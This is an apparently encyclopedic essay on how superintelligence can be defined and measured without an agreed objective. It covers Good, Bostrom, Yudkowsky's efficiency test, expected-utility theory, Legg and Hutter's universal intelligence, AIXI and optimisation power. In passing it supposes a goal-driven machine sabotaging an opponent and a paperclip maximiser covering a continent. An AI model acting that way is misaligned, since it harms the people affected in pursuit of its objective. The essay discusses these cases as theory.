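# Defining superintelligence when the objective is unclear

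## What superintelligence means and where the objective enters

A superintelligence is a hypothetical system, usually a computer program, that far outperforms any human at nearly everything that takes thought. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have defined it in broadly this way since the 1960s.

To say that one system performs better than another, we need an objective, which is whatever ranks outcomes as better or worse for the purpose of judging performance. The rules of chess provide one, so two chess programs can play a match to find out which is stronger. There are no such rules for running a hospital or advising a government. People who agree about every fact of the outcome may still disagree about whether it was good, and therefore about which of two systems did the job better. A definition of superintelligence that covers all of thought is subject to these disagreements,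 which don't arise when comparing chess programs.

### The main definitions

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion".

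The objective enters Good's definition with the verb "surpass". Good assumed that each intellectual activity has its own standard of success. Some do, such as mathematical proof, where a proof is either valid or invalid, but drafting a constitution has no such clear standard. Machine design, which his argument depends on, falls somewhere in between. A better machine is better for some purpose, and the intelligence explosion follows only if each generation improves on the last by the same measure, skill at designing machines.

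In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) described superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science among those fields. Later writers usually repeat the version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another wording, "many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague. Wilks explains that the definition has to include many domains because computers have long outperformed people in narrow ones such as arithmetic and chess.

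Bostrom left open what the system consists of and whether it is conscious. In 1998 he did rule out companies and the scientific community, on the ground that they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single person can. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. (The book later admitted a collective form of superintelligence, in which many smaller intellects work together.)

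The book's phrase "domains of interest" does not specify whose interest counts. The earlier wording has a different problem, because "general wisdom" fits awkwardly in a list of performances. Wisdom includes choosing good aims as well as achieving them, so an examiner cannot assess a system's wisdom without already having a view of which aims are worthwhile.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, tied superintelligence to the system's own goals. His online encyclopedia entry *Superintelligent*, last revised in 2016, grades machine performance in a domain from subhuman, through par-human and two degrees of superhuman, to optimal. A superintelligence is strongly superhuman in every cognitive domain, or optimal where nobody could do better, as in noughts and crosses. Even in this simple game, a machine's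 behaviour depends on its objective. Yudkowsky remarks that a machine intent on winning a real-world game might sabotage its opponent, whereas one that aimed only to play the best legal moves would accept a draw.

He pairs the grades with a test he calls efficiency, which Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* explains in full (Arbital was an online encyclopedia of AI alignment). The test has two halves. An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to humans, if no human can predict the direction of its errors. It may not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but no human should be able to predict that it will guess ten per cent too high, because the agent could use the same reasoning to correct its guess.

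The instrumental half concerns action, and it takes two more terms to state. A policy is a full description of what a system does in each situation it may meet. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes. Write U for the agent's utility function and E[U | π] for the utility one would expect, on average, from following the policy π. An agent that follows π₀ is instrumentally efficient, relative to humans, if no human can find a policy π₁ with

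E[U | π₁] > E[U | π₀].

The standard illustration is a machine whose only objective is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose somebody predicts that it will adopt a certain plan, and a bystander thinks of another that seems to yield more paperclips. If the machine is efficient, either it will not adopt the first plan or the bystander has miscounted.

The U in that inequality stands for the agent's own preferences, so a machine that covers a continent in paperclips may pass the test, and observers can run the test without agreeing about what is good. They do need to know the agent's preferences independently of its behaviour. If an observer constructs U from the behaviour itself, assigning 1 to whatever happened and 0 to everything else, even a stone lying in a field counts as perfectly efficient.

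An observer can sometimes show that a system fails the test without settling on one U. Arbital's example is the corporation. On any reasonable account of a corporation's goal, such as discounted future cash flow, outsiders can often point to something it could do better, and share prices commonly rise when a firm corrects a mistake that many traders had recognised for years. Corporations are therefore not superintelligent by this test, whichever reasonable account one prefers. Showing that a system passes is harder, because it requires either knowing the right U or finding no failure under any candidate. The bar is also very high. A reader objected in a comment on the entry that efficiency is sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none, and Yudkowsky concedes nearly as much in his own entry on superintelligence.

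MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* offers a similar working definition of intelligence as an agent's power to optimise the world according to its preferences, divided by the resources it uses. In a footnote, it acknowledges that this is vague and suggests measuring that power over a "canonical" distribution of preferences and environments. The distribution would be weighted by human concerns, so that science counts for more than abstract art, and success in the solar system for more than success inside a black hole. This changes the definition substantially, because the result now depends on the preferences of the people who choose the weights as well as the agent's.

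*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the most elaborate recent account. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system with superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. This definition of ASI excludes AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain.

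Genewein and colleagues set the human standard at large groups of experts, whereas Good and Bostrom had compared the machine with the cleverest individual. The standard is the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the entire human population could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. To illustrate the scale, they imagine tens of thousands of experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology and textbooks of 2010. They specify a date because people become more capable as their tools improve, which moves the human standard. In the extreme case, humanity could match a superintelligence at any task by building one first and handing it the task, which a team with ten years and the equipment of 2010 could not do.

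*From AGI to ASI* considers which tasks a superintelligence must be superhuman at and which humans it should be compared with. It specifies the humans in detail but the tasks only loosely. Genewein and colleagues use universal intelligence as a guide to the tasks, though they do not mean it literally. It is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks weighted more. Readers who find this set too broad may exclude tasks outside current and future human interest or give them less weight.

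Each task in that framework already has a reward function, which is a utility function expressed as rewards given step by step as the system acts. Human interest then determines which tasks count, and how much. The comparison group needs an objective too, because ten thousand experts can't be well coordinated unless they agree on what they are trying to do. That agreement is easy to imagine if the problem is the structure of a protein. If the problem is how to reform a pension system, they might spend the ten years disagreeing about what the reform is for.

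### What a utility function can represent

*Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, contains a theorem about when a utility function exists and what its numbers mean.

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. In the usual modern statement, the preferences must meet four conditions:

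- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers L to M and M to N, some gamble between L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery, in the same proportion, into both L and M does not change which of them the agent prefers.

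If the preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function u such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of L(x)u(x) over the outcomes x, where L(x) is the probability of x. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the four conditions. An agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples violates transitivity, so no utility function represents its preferences and its success cannot be scored on a single scale.

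The theorem also shows that a second function v represents the same preferences as u if and only if v = au + b for some numbers a and b, with a positive. The unit and the zero point are therefore arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and everything else is fixed.

Alice, for example, likes pepperoni pizza best and pineapple pizza least. We can set u at 1 for pepperoni and 0 for pineapple, then find the gamble between them that she likes exactly as much as getting mushroom for sure. If that gamble is a 70 per cent chance of pepperoni and a 30 per cent chance of pineapple, mushroom gets 0.7. With a = 10 and b = −5, the same preferences give 5 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and −5 for pineapple. On either scale, the step from pineapple to mushroom is seven tenths of the step from pineapple to pepperoni.

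Yudkowsky's inequality compares two policies under one utility function, so changing the function's unit or zero point cannot reverse it. This doesn't hold for comparisons between agents with different utility functions. Suppose Alice reaches 0.7 on her scale and Bob reaches 0.6 on his. The theorem doesn't make those numbers comparable, and rescaling Bob's utility function could put him ahead without changing his preferences.

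The theorem also takes preferences as given rather than supplying them. It establishes when numbers can represent those preferences. A person with exactly opposite tastes meets the four conditions as well as Alice does.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the theorem in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their rough summary, any entity that pursues some outcomes over others must either be inefficient or be well described by probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. This goes somewhat beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern, who took probabilities as objective chances, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out. Deriving beliefs from preferences as well requires later theorems such as Leonard Savage's. The claim about inefficiency rests on separate "money-pump"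 arguments, in which an agent with inconsistent preferences pays repeatedly to end up where it started. Neither correction affects the point relevant here, which is that one can check beliefs for accuracy, while the utility function is a free parameter.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction, which is forecasting what will happen, and steering, which is bringing about chosen outcomes.

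An examiner can score a prediction by waiting to see what happens, provided the scoring rule is sensible. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. An honest report then scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64 because it leaves out the second term.) A false claim of certainty averages 0.8, so this rule rewards exaggeration. Using the logarithm of the probability as the score fixes this. With natural logarithms, the honest report averages about −0.50, a report of 90 per cent averages about −0.54, and a claim of certainty risks a score of negative infinity.

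Other scoring rules also reward honesty. The logarithmic rule gives the same total score whether the examiner treats the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground as one question or two, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it is the only rule that does. Forecasters who start from the same information tend to converge as they improve, because there is one reality to check their forecasts against.

Steering has no such reality to be checked against. Yudkowsky and Soares mention generals on opposite sides of a war, who can be equally skilled while wanting opposite things. They also give an everyday example, in which Alice likes pepperoni and hates pineapple, while Bob likes pineapple and dislikes pepperoni. Ending up with a pineapple pizza would mean that Bob had steered well but that Alice had steered badly. Someone who watched them both order, pay and eat without knowing their tastes couldn't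 tell which of them was competent.

The contrast between prediction and steering needs qualifying on both sides. A scoring rule determines how each answer is marked, but not which questions are asked. If one forecaster is better on the weather and another on elections, which is better overall depends on the mix of questions. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some steering strategies are good for almost any destination, since an instructor can teach people to drive without asking where they want to go. This is the best reason to hope that general capability means something before anyone has named a goal. It is less clear how far this generality extends, because lessons on parking in town take time away from lessons on driving over ice.

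Prediction and steering are different ways of scoring a machine's work, not separate parts of the machine. To predict the physical world well, a system may have to design an experiment, build the apparatus and change the plan when the magnets prove too weak, all of which is steering.

### A comparison with a blank in it

Suppose that a hospital tries two scheduling systems in alternate months. Under system A the staff treat 120 patients a day and make three serious errors; under system B they treat 100 and make one. Let one serious error count for as much as c treated patients. A's lead is then

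(120 − 3c) − (100 − c) = 20 − 2c,

so A is ahead if c is below 10 and B is ahead if c is above 10. Further months of data would make the counts more exact and would reveal nothing about c, which is a judgement about how much errors matter. "A is more capable than B" is incomplete until somebody supplies an objective. "A is more capable than B at treating patients, where an error cancels five treatments" is complete, and true.

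Science can progress with a vague term as long as everyone can recognise an improvement. MIRI argues that vague terms are workable, using the example of the self-driving car, a phrase that has had many loose definitions since the 1930s. Nobody settled whether a car counted if it followed a buried cable, or if it drove itself for 98.2 per cent of a trip across the United States in 1995, and the cars improved anyway. Engineers who disagreed about the definition still agreed that a car should arrive without hitting anything. In the hospital, people disagree about which direction is forward, and if c is in dispute, a move from B to A is progress to one person and decline to another.

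People trying to fill the blank often confuse three questions: what a system does pursue, what it should pursue, and what it should be scored on. In the hospital, the answers could easily differ. Training may have produced a scheduler that pursues short queues, while its makers and its patients may think it should pursue health over many years. The ministry that pays for it may score it on patients treated per day, because that is what the ministry can count. The first question is factual. The second belongs to ethics, or to whoever has the authority to decide. The third depends on why the examiner wants a score, so a buyer, a safety inspector and a rival manufacturer may each have good reason to choose a different test.

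Confusing the objective a system is scored on with the objective it pursues leads to mistakes. A high score on patients treated does not show that the scheduler aims to treat patients, and an examiner may mistake indifference for inability when the score is low. Bob, for example, will seem unable to obtain pepperoni pizzas until somebody gives him a reason to want one. Yudkowsky's efficiency test scores an agent on whatever it actually pursues, so passing does not show that the agent's objective is good. Genewein and colleagues score a system on what is of interest to humans, which leaves open what a system with a superhuman score would be trying to do.

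When the objective is unclear, an examiner could average over every possible objective or look for a measure that doesn't depend on a goal. An observer could try to infer the objective from the system's behaviour. People could supply one by combining their preferences, either their current ones or those they would have with better information and more time to think. For a firm, a market or a group of AI systems, the objective might be whatever the members' joint behaviour tends to maximise. An examiner could also keep every reasonable objective and call one system more capable than another only if it does at least as well on all of them and better on at least one.

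## Averaging performance over every possible objective

If nobody has supplied an objective, an examiner can score a system on every possible objective and take the average. Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the best-known version of this idea in *Universal Intelligence*. They reviewed definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, which gives a single number for any system, from a program that acts at random to the most intelligent machine possible.

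### The formula

In this framework a system and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the system responds with an action. For example, in a game where a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward for a correct guess is the coins. Always guessing one head is the best policy if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

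Legg and Hutter specify the objective through rewards, which work for people, dogs and simple programs. Explaining a goal in words works for people but not for dogs or simple programs. They also considered building a goal into each system, but then each system could have only one. With rewards, every system has the same goal in a narrow sense, to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it. Each environment thus combines a world with an objective, and the list of all computable environments contains every objective that a program can express as rewards.

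Write π for the system's policy and m for an environment. The system's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) V(π, m),

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

- V(π, m) is the total reward that the policy earns in m on average. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- A computable environment is one whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It may still involve chance, as coin tossing does.
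- K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of m, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of m in the average. Each additional bit of program halves the weight.

The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. When a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58. If simple environments have most of the weight, a system that expects simple patterns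 will earn more reward on average than one that doesn't.

Opposite objectives don't cancel out in an average over all objectives. Suppose one environment rewards moving left and another rewards moving right. Their programs are about equally long, so they have about equal weight. A system that always moves left gets all the reward in the first environment and none in the second, while a system that tries both directions and keeps to whichever is rewarded gets nearly all the reward in both. The score measures how well a system adapts to whatever objective the rewards reveal, so nobody has to decide which direction is better.

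By this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, because it gets little reward outside chess. A program that only records which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher. A version that remembers two steps instead of one scores higher still, since it can learn, for example, that alternating between two actions brings reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would rank. Much of the human brain specialises in signals from the human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might do better than people across all computable environments.

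### AIXI

The policy with the highest possible score is AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined a few years earlier. It starts by treating every computable environment m as a hypothesis with a prior weight of 2^(−K(m)). After every observation it updates these weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted the observation. It then considers every possible course of action and takes the step with the highest expected total reward.

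AIXI is not the best agent in every environment. Legg and Hutter describe a questioner who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering yes every time, but this questioner shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Almost any mistake is beneficial in some environment. AIXI performs best on average because an environment with an exception at the thirteenth note generally takes more bits to describe than one without it, and so has less weight in the average.

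No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI, and the approximations improve with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need resources that grow very rapidly to keep making modest gains.

Genewein and colleagues use the score as informal grounding for their definition of superintelligence. They place AIXI at the far end of a continuous scale, with AGI and ASI at earlier points, so they can discuss the route from AGI to ASI without fixing an exact threshold for either. The theory also gives them a reason to value breadth. A specialised system may beat AIXI on one benchmark, but AIXI eventually overtakes any specialist as the set of tasks grows, provided that both have learned from the same data. They add that AIXI is a learning method, so it is fairer to compare it with a model's architecture and training procedure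 than with the finished model.

This informal use depends on the assumption that a system far ahead under one reasonable set of weights will also be far ahead under another.

### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only three tasks: a maze, a card game and a negotiation. System A scores 0.9 on the maze and 0.2 on each of the others. System B scores 0.4 on the maze and 0.6 on each of the others. On one computer, the shortest programs for the three tasks are 1, 2 and 3 bits long, which gives weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. (Real programs would be far longer, but only the differences in length affect the ranking.) The totals are

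A: 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.2 × 1/8 = 0.525
B: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 1/8 = 0.425

and A wins. Now take a computer with built-in instructions for dealing cards and exchanging offers. On this one the maze has the longest program, at 3 bits, while the card game takes 1 and the negotiation 2. The weights become 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4, and the totals are

A: 0.9 × 1/8 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/4 = 0.2625
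B: 0.4 × 1/8 + 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.5

so B wins, though neither system has changed. In general, A leads when the weight of the maze is more than 0.8 times the combined weight of the other two tasks. More testing would pin down the 0.8 more exactly but, as with errors in the hospital, would not tell anyone how much the maze should count.

Legg and Hutter argue in defence that Kolmogorov complexity depends only slightly on the computer used to define it, which they call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program of fixed length, so changing the reference machine changes any task's complexity, K, by at most that length. This difference hardly matters when measuring the complexity of very long strings, but it matters more in the score, where K is an exponent. In the example, no program's length changes by more than two bits,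 but a translation program of 100 bits would allow a single weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

They acknowledge that changing the reference machine may reverse the ranking of two agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent systems if the reference machine is simple, and found that the ranking of their own simple examples was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. This expectation rests on a few easy cases. It is most plausible when one system is better at nearly everything, and least plausible when two systems have different strengths, as A and B do.

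Rewards also need weighting over time. Legg and Hutter compare a system that earns 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the first has 90 and the second 36. The second catches up at step 640 and stays ahead from then on. Which is better depends on how much later rewards count. A discount rate would settle that, but they did not want an adjustable number in the definition. Instead, they limit the total reward in each environment to 1, so that each environment sets its own balance between early and late reward. How much patience matters then depends on how the environments are weighted.

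### Bad reference machines

A badly chosen reference machine causes a predictor to make at most a fixed number of extra mistakes. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) show that no such guarantee exists for AIXI. A predictor finds out what happened whether or not it predicted correctly, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it can keep a false belief about an untried action forever.

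Leike and Hutter's main construction starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They define a world that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent does nothing, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else, an outcome they call hell. They then choose a prior, which they call dogmatic, that gives this world far more weight than the ordinary mixture.

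Suppose the world with hell in it has 100 times the weight of the ordinary mixture. AIXI then assigns about 99 per cent probability to hell. Doing nothing never changes that probability, because both hypotheses predict the same observations when the agent does nothing. If the best possible future is worth 1, acting is worth at most about 0.0099, the probability that there is no hell. AIXI will therefore do nothing as long as doing nothing is worth more than 0.01.

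The same construction works for any computable policy, however bad, so AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score when one reference machine supplies its prior and another supplies the weights used to score it. With suitably chosen weights, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the highest score. Legg and Hutter listed objectivity among the strengths of universal intelligence in 2007, but in 2015 Hutter and Leike called the measure "entirely subjective".

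Systems can also be compared without weights, one environment at a time. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from other policies.

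A comparison that includes every computable task and uses no weights will never rank one system above another. If two policies receive different total rewards in some environment, then at some point, after identical histories, they must choose different actions. There is a computable environment that produces exactly that history, then gives the maximum reward forever to an agent that takes the first policy's action and nothing to any other. The second policy does worse there. Swapping the two actions gives an environment where the first policy does worse, so neither policy is at least as good as the other in every environment.

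These constructions are artificial, as Leike and Hutter partly concede. They describe another of their reference machines, on which every policy is equally good for an agent with a finite lifetime, as unnatural. A defender of universal intelligence can answer that nobody sensible would choose a machine with a hell for anyone who acts. But it is hard to define a sensible machine. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the machine's own complexity, for instance its number of states and symbols, and cited Markus Müller's attempt to identify the simplest machines. They said that nobody had found an elegant solution, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter still saw no answer in sight.

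Leike and Hutter also mention that an agent with an additional drive to explore would suffer less from a bad prior. That would improve the agent, but the examiner would still need weights to score it.

### Should simple environments count for more?

Weighting every objective equally, which would seem the most neutral choice, gives every system the same average performance. The "no free lunch" theorem of David Wolpert and William Macready (1997) states, roughly, that all methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem counts the same. Legg and Hutter report Bruce Edmonds's objection that, because of this theorem, universal intelligence is impossible.

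For example, suppose the task is to predict the next digit of a binary sequence that begins 0, 0. The next digit can be 0 or 1. If both possibilities count equally, a rule that predicts the pattern will continue is right half the time, and so is a rule that predicts it will break. The same is true after any longer beginning, because 0 comes next in half of the possible sequences and 1 in the other half.

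Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, which they don't use. This is mathematically correct, but the preference for simplicity still needs a justification. With equal weights, the best learner does no better on average than flipping a coin, and it scores higher under their formula only because the formula gives more weight to orderly environments.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) reject Legg and Hutter's justification for giving simpler environments more weight. They welcome the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions across many environments. But they know of no serious foundation for the belief that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, and they doubt that people mean the same thing by "simple". Statisticians and computer scientists have good reasons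 to prefer simple hypotheses, such as that they need less computation and their conclusions carry over better to new data, but none of these reasons requires the truth to be simple. If several hypotheses fit the evidence, Dominitz and Manski would rather keep them all and report what each one predicts.

Surveys with missing answers, which are their main concern, show why the objection matters. Suppose 60 per cent of a sample answer a yes-or-no question, and half of those say yes. The simplest hypothesis is that people who did not answer resemble those who did, so half the population would say yes. But the true figure could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who did not answer would have said no, to 70 per cent, if they would all have said yes. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow this range, so more data of this kind cannot be relied on to correct a bad prior,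 as enough evidence usually does. A system that acts on 50 per cent and one that prepares for anything from 30 to 70 may behave differently forever, and which of them scores higher depends on the weights.

Defenders reply that the charge of vagueness is too strong against universal intelligence itself, because K is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. They add that some preference for simplicity is unavoidable, because there are only finitely many programs of any given length, so weights with a finite total must eventually become tiny as programs grow longer. However, the first million tasks on the list could still come in any order.

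Genewein and colleagues argue that algorithmic information theory, the study of shortest programs, motivates the simplicity prior from first principles. They cite the guarantee that no other prediction method makes fewer mistakes, on average over all computable environments, than one using this prior. This guarantee won't persuade someone who doubts the prior, because the average gives more weight to the environments that the prior favours.

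A better answer does not assume that the world is simple. Leike and Hutter recall that, on any fixed sequence a program can generate, a predictor using the simplicity prior makes no more mistakes than a multiple of the sequence's complexity. If the truth is complicated, the predictor takes longer to find it but still does. This answers the objection whenever the predictor learns how each prediction turned out. It does not help with the survey, because nobody learns what the silent people would have said.

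Dominitz and Manski also place the score within decision theory. Averaging over possible environments, weighted by their probabilities, is the Bayesian way of choosing under uncertainty, but decision theorists also have criteria that don't require these probabilities.

### Ability and willingness

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the score would still measure success at goals that come from outside the system. A version of AIXI could learn and plan in the same way but seek the lowest possible reward. It would have to understand every environment as thoroughly as AIXI does, yet it would get the lowest possible score, below that of a program that acts at random. Legg and Hutter allow for this case in passing when they rank the random agent lowest among those that are "not actively trying to perform badly".

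A dispute about AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, raises the same issue. In *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, Jebari and Lundborg (2020) define intelligence as an agent's ability to change the world in accordance with its own desires. They describe AlphaZero as desiring to arrange the pieces on a board into a winning position. Because it does this better than any human, they count it as superintelligent with regard to that goal, even though it can do nothing else. A cat, by contrast, can act in many kinds of situation but isn't superintelligent at anything.

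One argument is that people often underrate machines by ascribing the wrong goal to them. A thermostat perfectly follows its only instruction, which is to switch on the air conditioning at a certain temperature. It seems stupid if we assume its goal is to keep the room comfortable, because it never closes the blinds against the sun.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* that Jebari and Lundborg had misquoted Legg and Hutter by inserting the word "its", which changed "achieve goals" to "achieve its goals". The original definition requires an intelligent agent to be able to achieve many kinds of goals, so neither AlphaZero nor Deep Blue qualifies.

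Ngo also thinks the altered definition fails on its own terms, because many goals take no intelligence to achieve. An agent whose only goal is never to act will achieve it in almost any environment. Requiring an agent to outperform humans does not help, because humans are bad at doing nothing and eventually have to act in order to eat.

Ngo is right that success at one's own goals is too easy a test when the goals are easy. Success at assigned goals is a better test of general ability, but it can underrate a capable machine that has other goals. For example, a machine whose only goal is making paperclips may be placed in an environment that rewards winning at chess. If it abandons the game to look for wire, it scores zero, the same as a machine that cannot learn the rules.

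Legg and Hutter considered an agent that has no objective, or no desire to use its intelligence on the world, and concluded that such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is reasonable for an agent that never does anything. But the paperclip machine does act, and its skill at acquiring wire is observable and affects anyone else who depends on that wire.

Ability is what a system would achieve if it pursued a goal, and willingness is whether it does pursue it. V(π, m) depends on both, so a low value could come from a lack of either. To measure ability alone, an examiner needs a way to give the system a goal. Payment often works for people and food for animals, although a rat that has just eaten may run a maze badly. Legg and Hutter note that even a hungry animal's result depends on both its skill at the task and its skill at discovering what the task is.

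In some programs, the goal is easy to change. If a chess engine has a separate component that rates positions, a programmer can reverse the ratings and see how well the engine plays to lose. The examiner could install one goal after another and average the results, which would be close to what the formula was meant to capture. With other systems, nobody may know how to change the goal without changing the abilities too. There is then no clear answer to how much such a system would achieve with a different goal, because it depends on which changed version of the system is meant.

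Legg and Hutter recognised that rewards do not really belong to the environment. The pain of touching something hot, for example, arises inside the person. But they did not want the agent to control its own rewards, because a perfect agent could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which they compare to taking drugs. They write that a more accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment. For convenience, they made the goal system part of the environment. This is harmless when the system being scored accepts the rewards as its goal.

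Ngo and his opponents agree that intelligence and agency are different. Ngo expects that separating them will require a definition of intelligence other than Legg and Hutter's.

### Restricting the tasks to those of human interest

Most computable tasks have nothing to do with anything people care about. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that average performance over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for useful systems in our world. Their possible remedies are to give tasks outside human interest less weight or to exclude them entirely, though excluding them would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

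The restriction works well in some cases where people have opposing aims. Suppose the set includes winning a lawsuit for the plaintiff and winning it for the defendant. A system that can do either will score well on both, and the examiner does not have to decide who deserves to win. People who disagree about which side should win can still agree that a capable lawyer should be able to represent either one.

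This approach works less well when people disagree about what counts as doing the task properly. Writing a news report is a task of human interest, but the framework needs a reward function for it. The reward could be based on accuracy, the number of people who read to the end, or the number who change their minds. Including all three as separate tasks avoids choosing one, but somebody still has to decide how much weight each gets. If A writes more accurate reports and B writes reports that more people finish, their ranking depends on those weights, as it did with the maze and the card game.

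Like Bostrom's "domains of interest", the phrase "current and future human interest" does not specify whose interest counts, and applying it also requires predicting future interests. A task that bores everyone today may matter greatly in fifty years. The AI systems people use in the meantime may partly shape what they want by then, so the systems being compared could influence the standard for comparing them.

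Genewein and colleagues mention that one could apply the softer restriction by changing the reference machine. A machine with built-in instructions for human languages, tools and institutions would have short programs for tasks that involve them, and those tasks would get large weights. B overtook A in the same way in the three-task example, but here the designer has a reason for choosing the built-in instructions. To choose them, the designer must already have a view of which human concerns matter most.

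## Measures of capability that name no goal

An average score over tasks depends on how the tasks are weighted, and people with different goals have reason to weight them differently. Several researchers have tried to avoid choosing weights by measuring something that seems useful for any goal, such as how unlikely an outcome a system can bring about, or how many options it keeps open. If such a measure worked, an examiner could call a machine superintelligent without saying what it should achieve.

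### Optimisation power

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. The calculation needs a ranking of the possible outcomes by the system's own preferences, and a way of measuring how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many outcomes, counting them will do. For an outcome x,

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as x ÷ all outcomes).

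Suppose a system reaches the outcome it ranks highest out of 1,024 possible outcomes. Only one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good, so the score is 10 bits. Exactly the same behavior gets a different score under a different ranking. If the ranking is reversed, that outcome is the worst, every outcome is at least as good, and the score is −log₂ 1 = 0. A ranking that puts the outcome 32nd gives 5 bits.

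Yudkowsky's formula for optimisation power includes an objective, but it is the system's own. This improves on universal intelligence in one respect, because a machine that cares only about paperclips can get a high score by making them. But the examiner has to find out how the system ranks outcomes. Yudkowsky imagines a coin that lands in a random-looking sequence over 30 flips. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation power. He proposes crediting a mind with a goal only when doing so shortens the total description of what happened. Specifying this sequence as a goal takes about 30 bits, which is as much as it could save, so there is no reason to suppose a mind was at work.

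Measuring the set of outcomes also involves a choice. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, makes this explicit by including a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose a gardener wants a tree to live. A living tree counts as 1 bit of optimisation where half of all untended trees survive, but as 10 bits in a desert where one in 1,024 survives.

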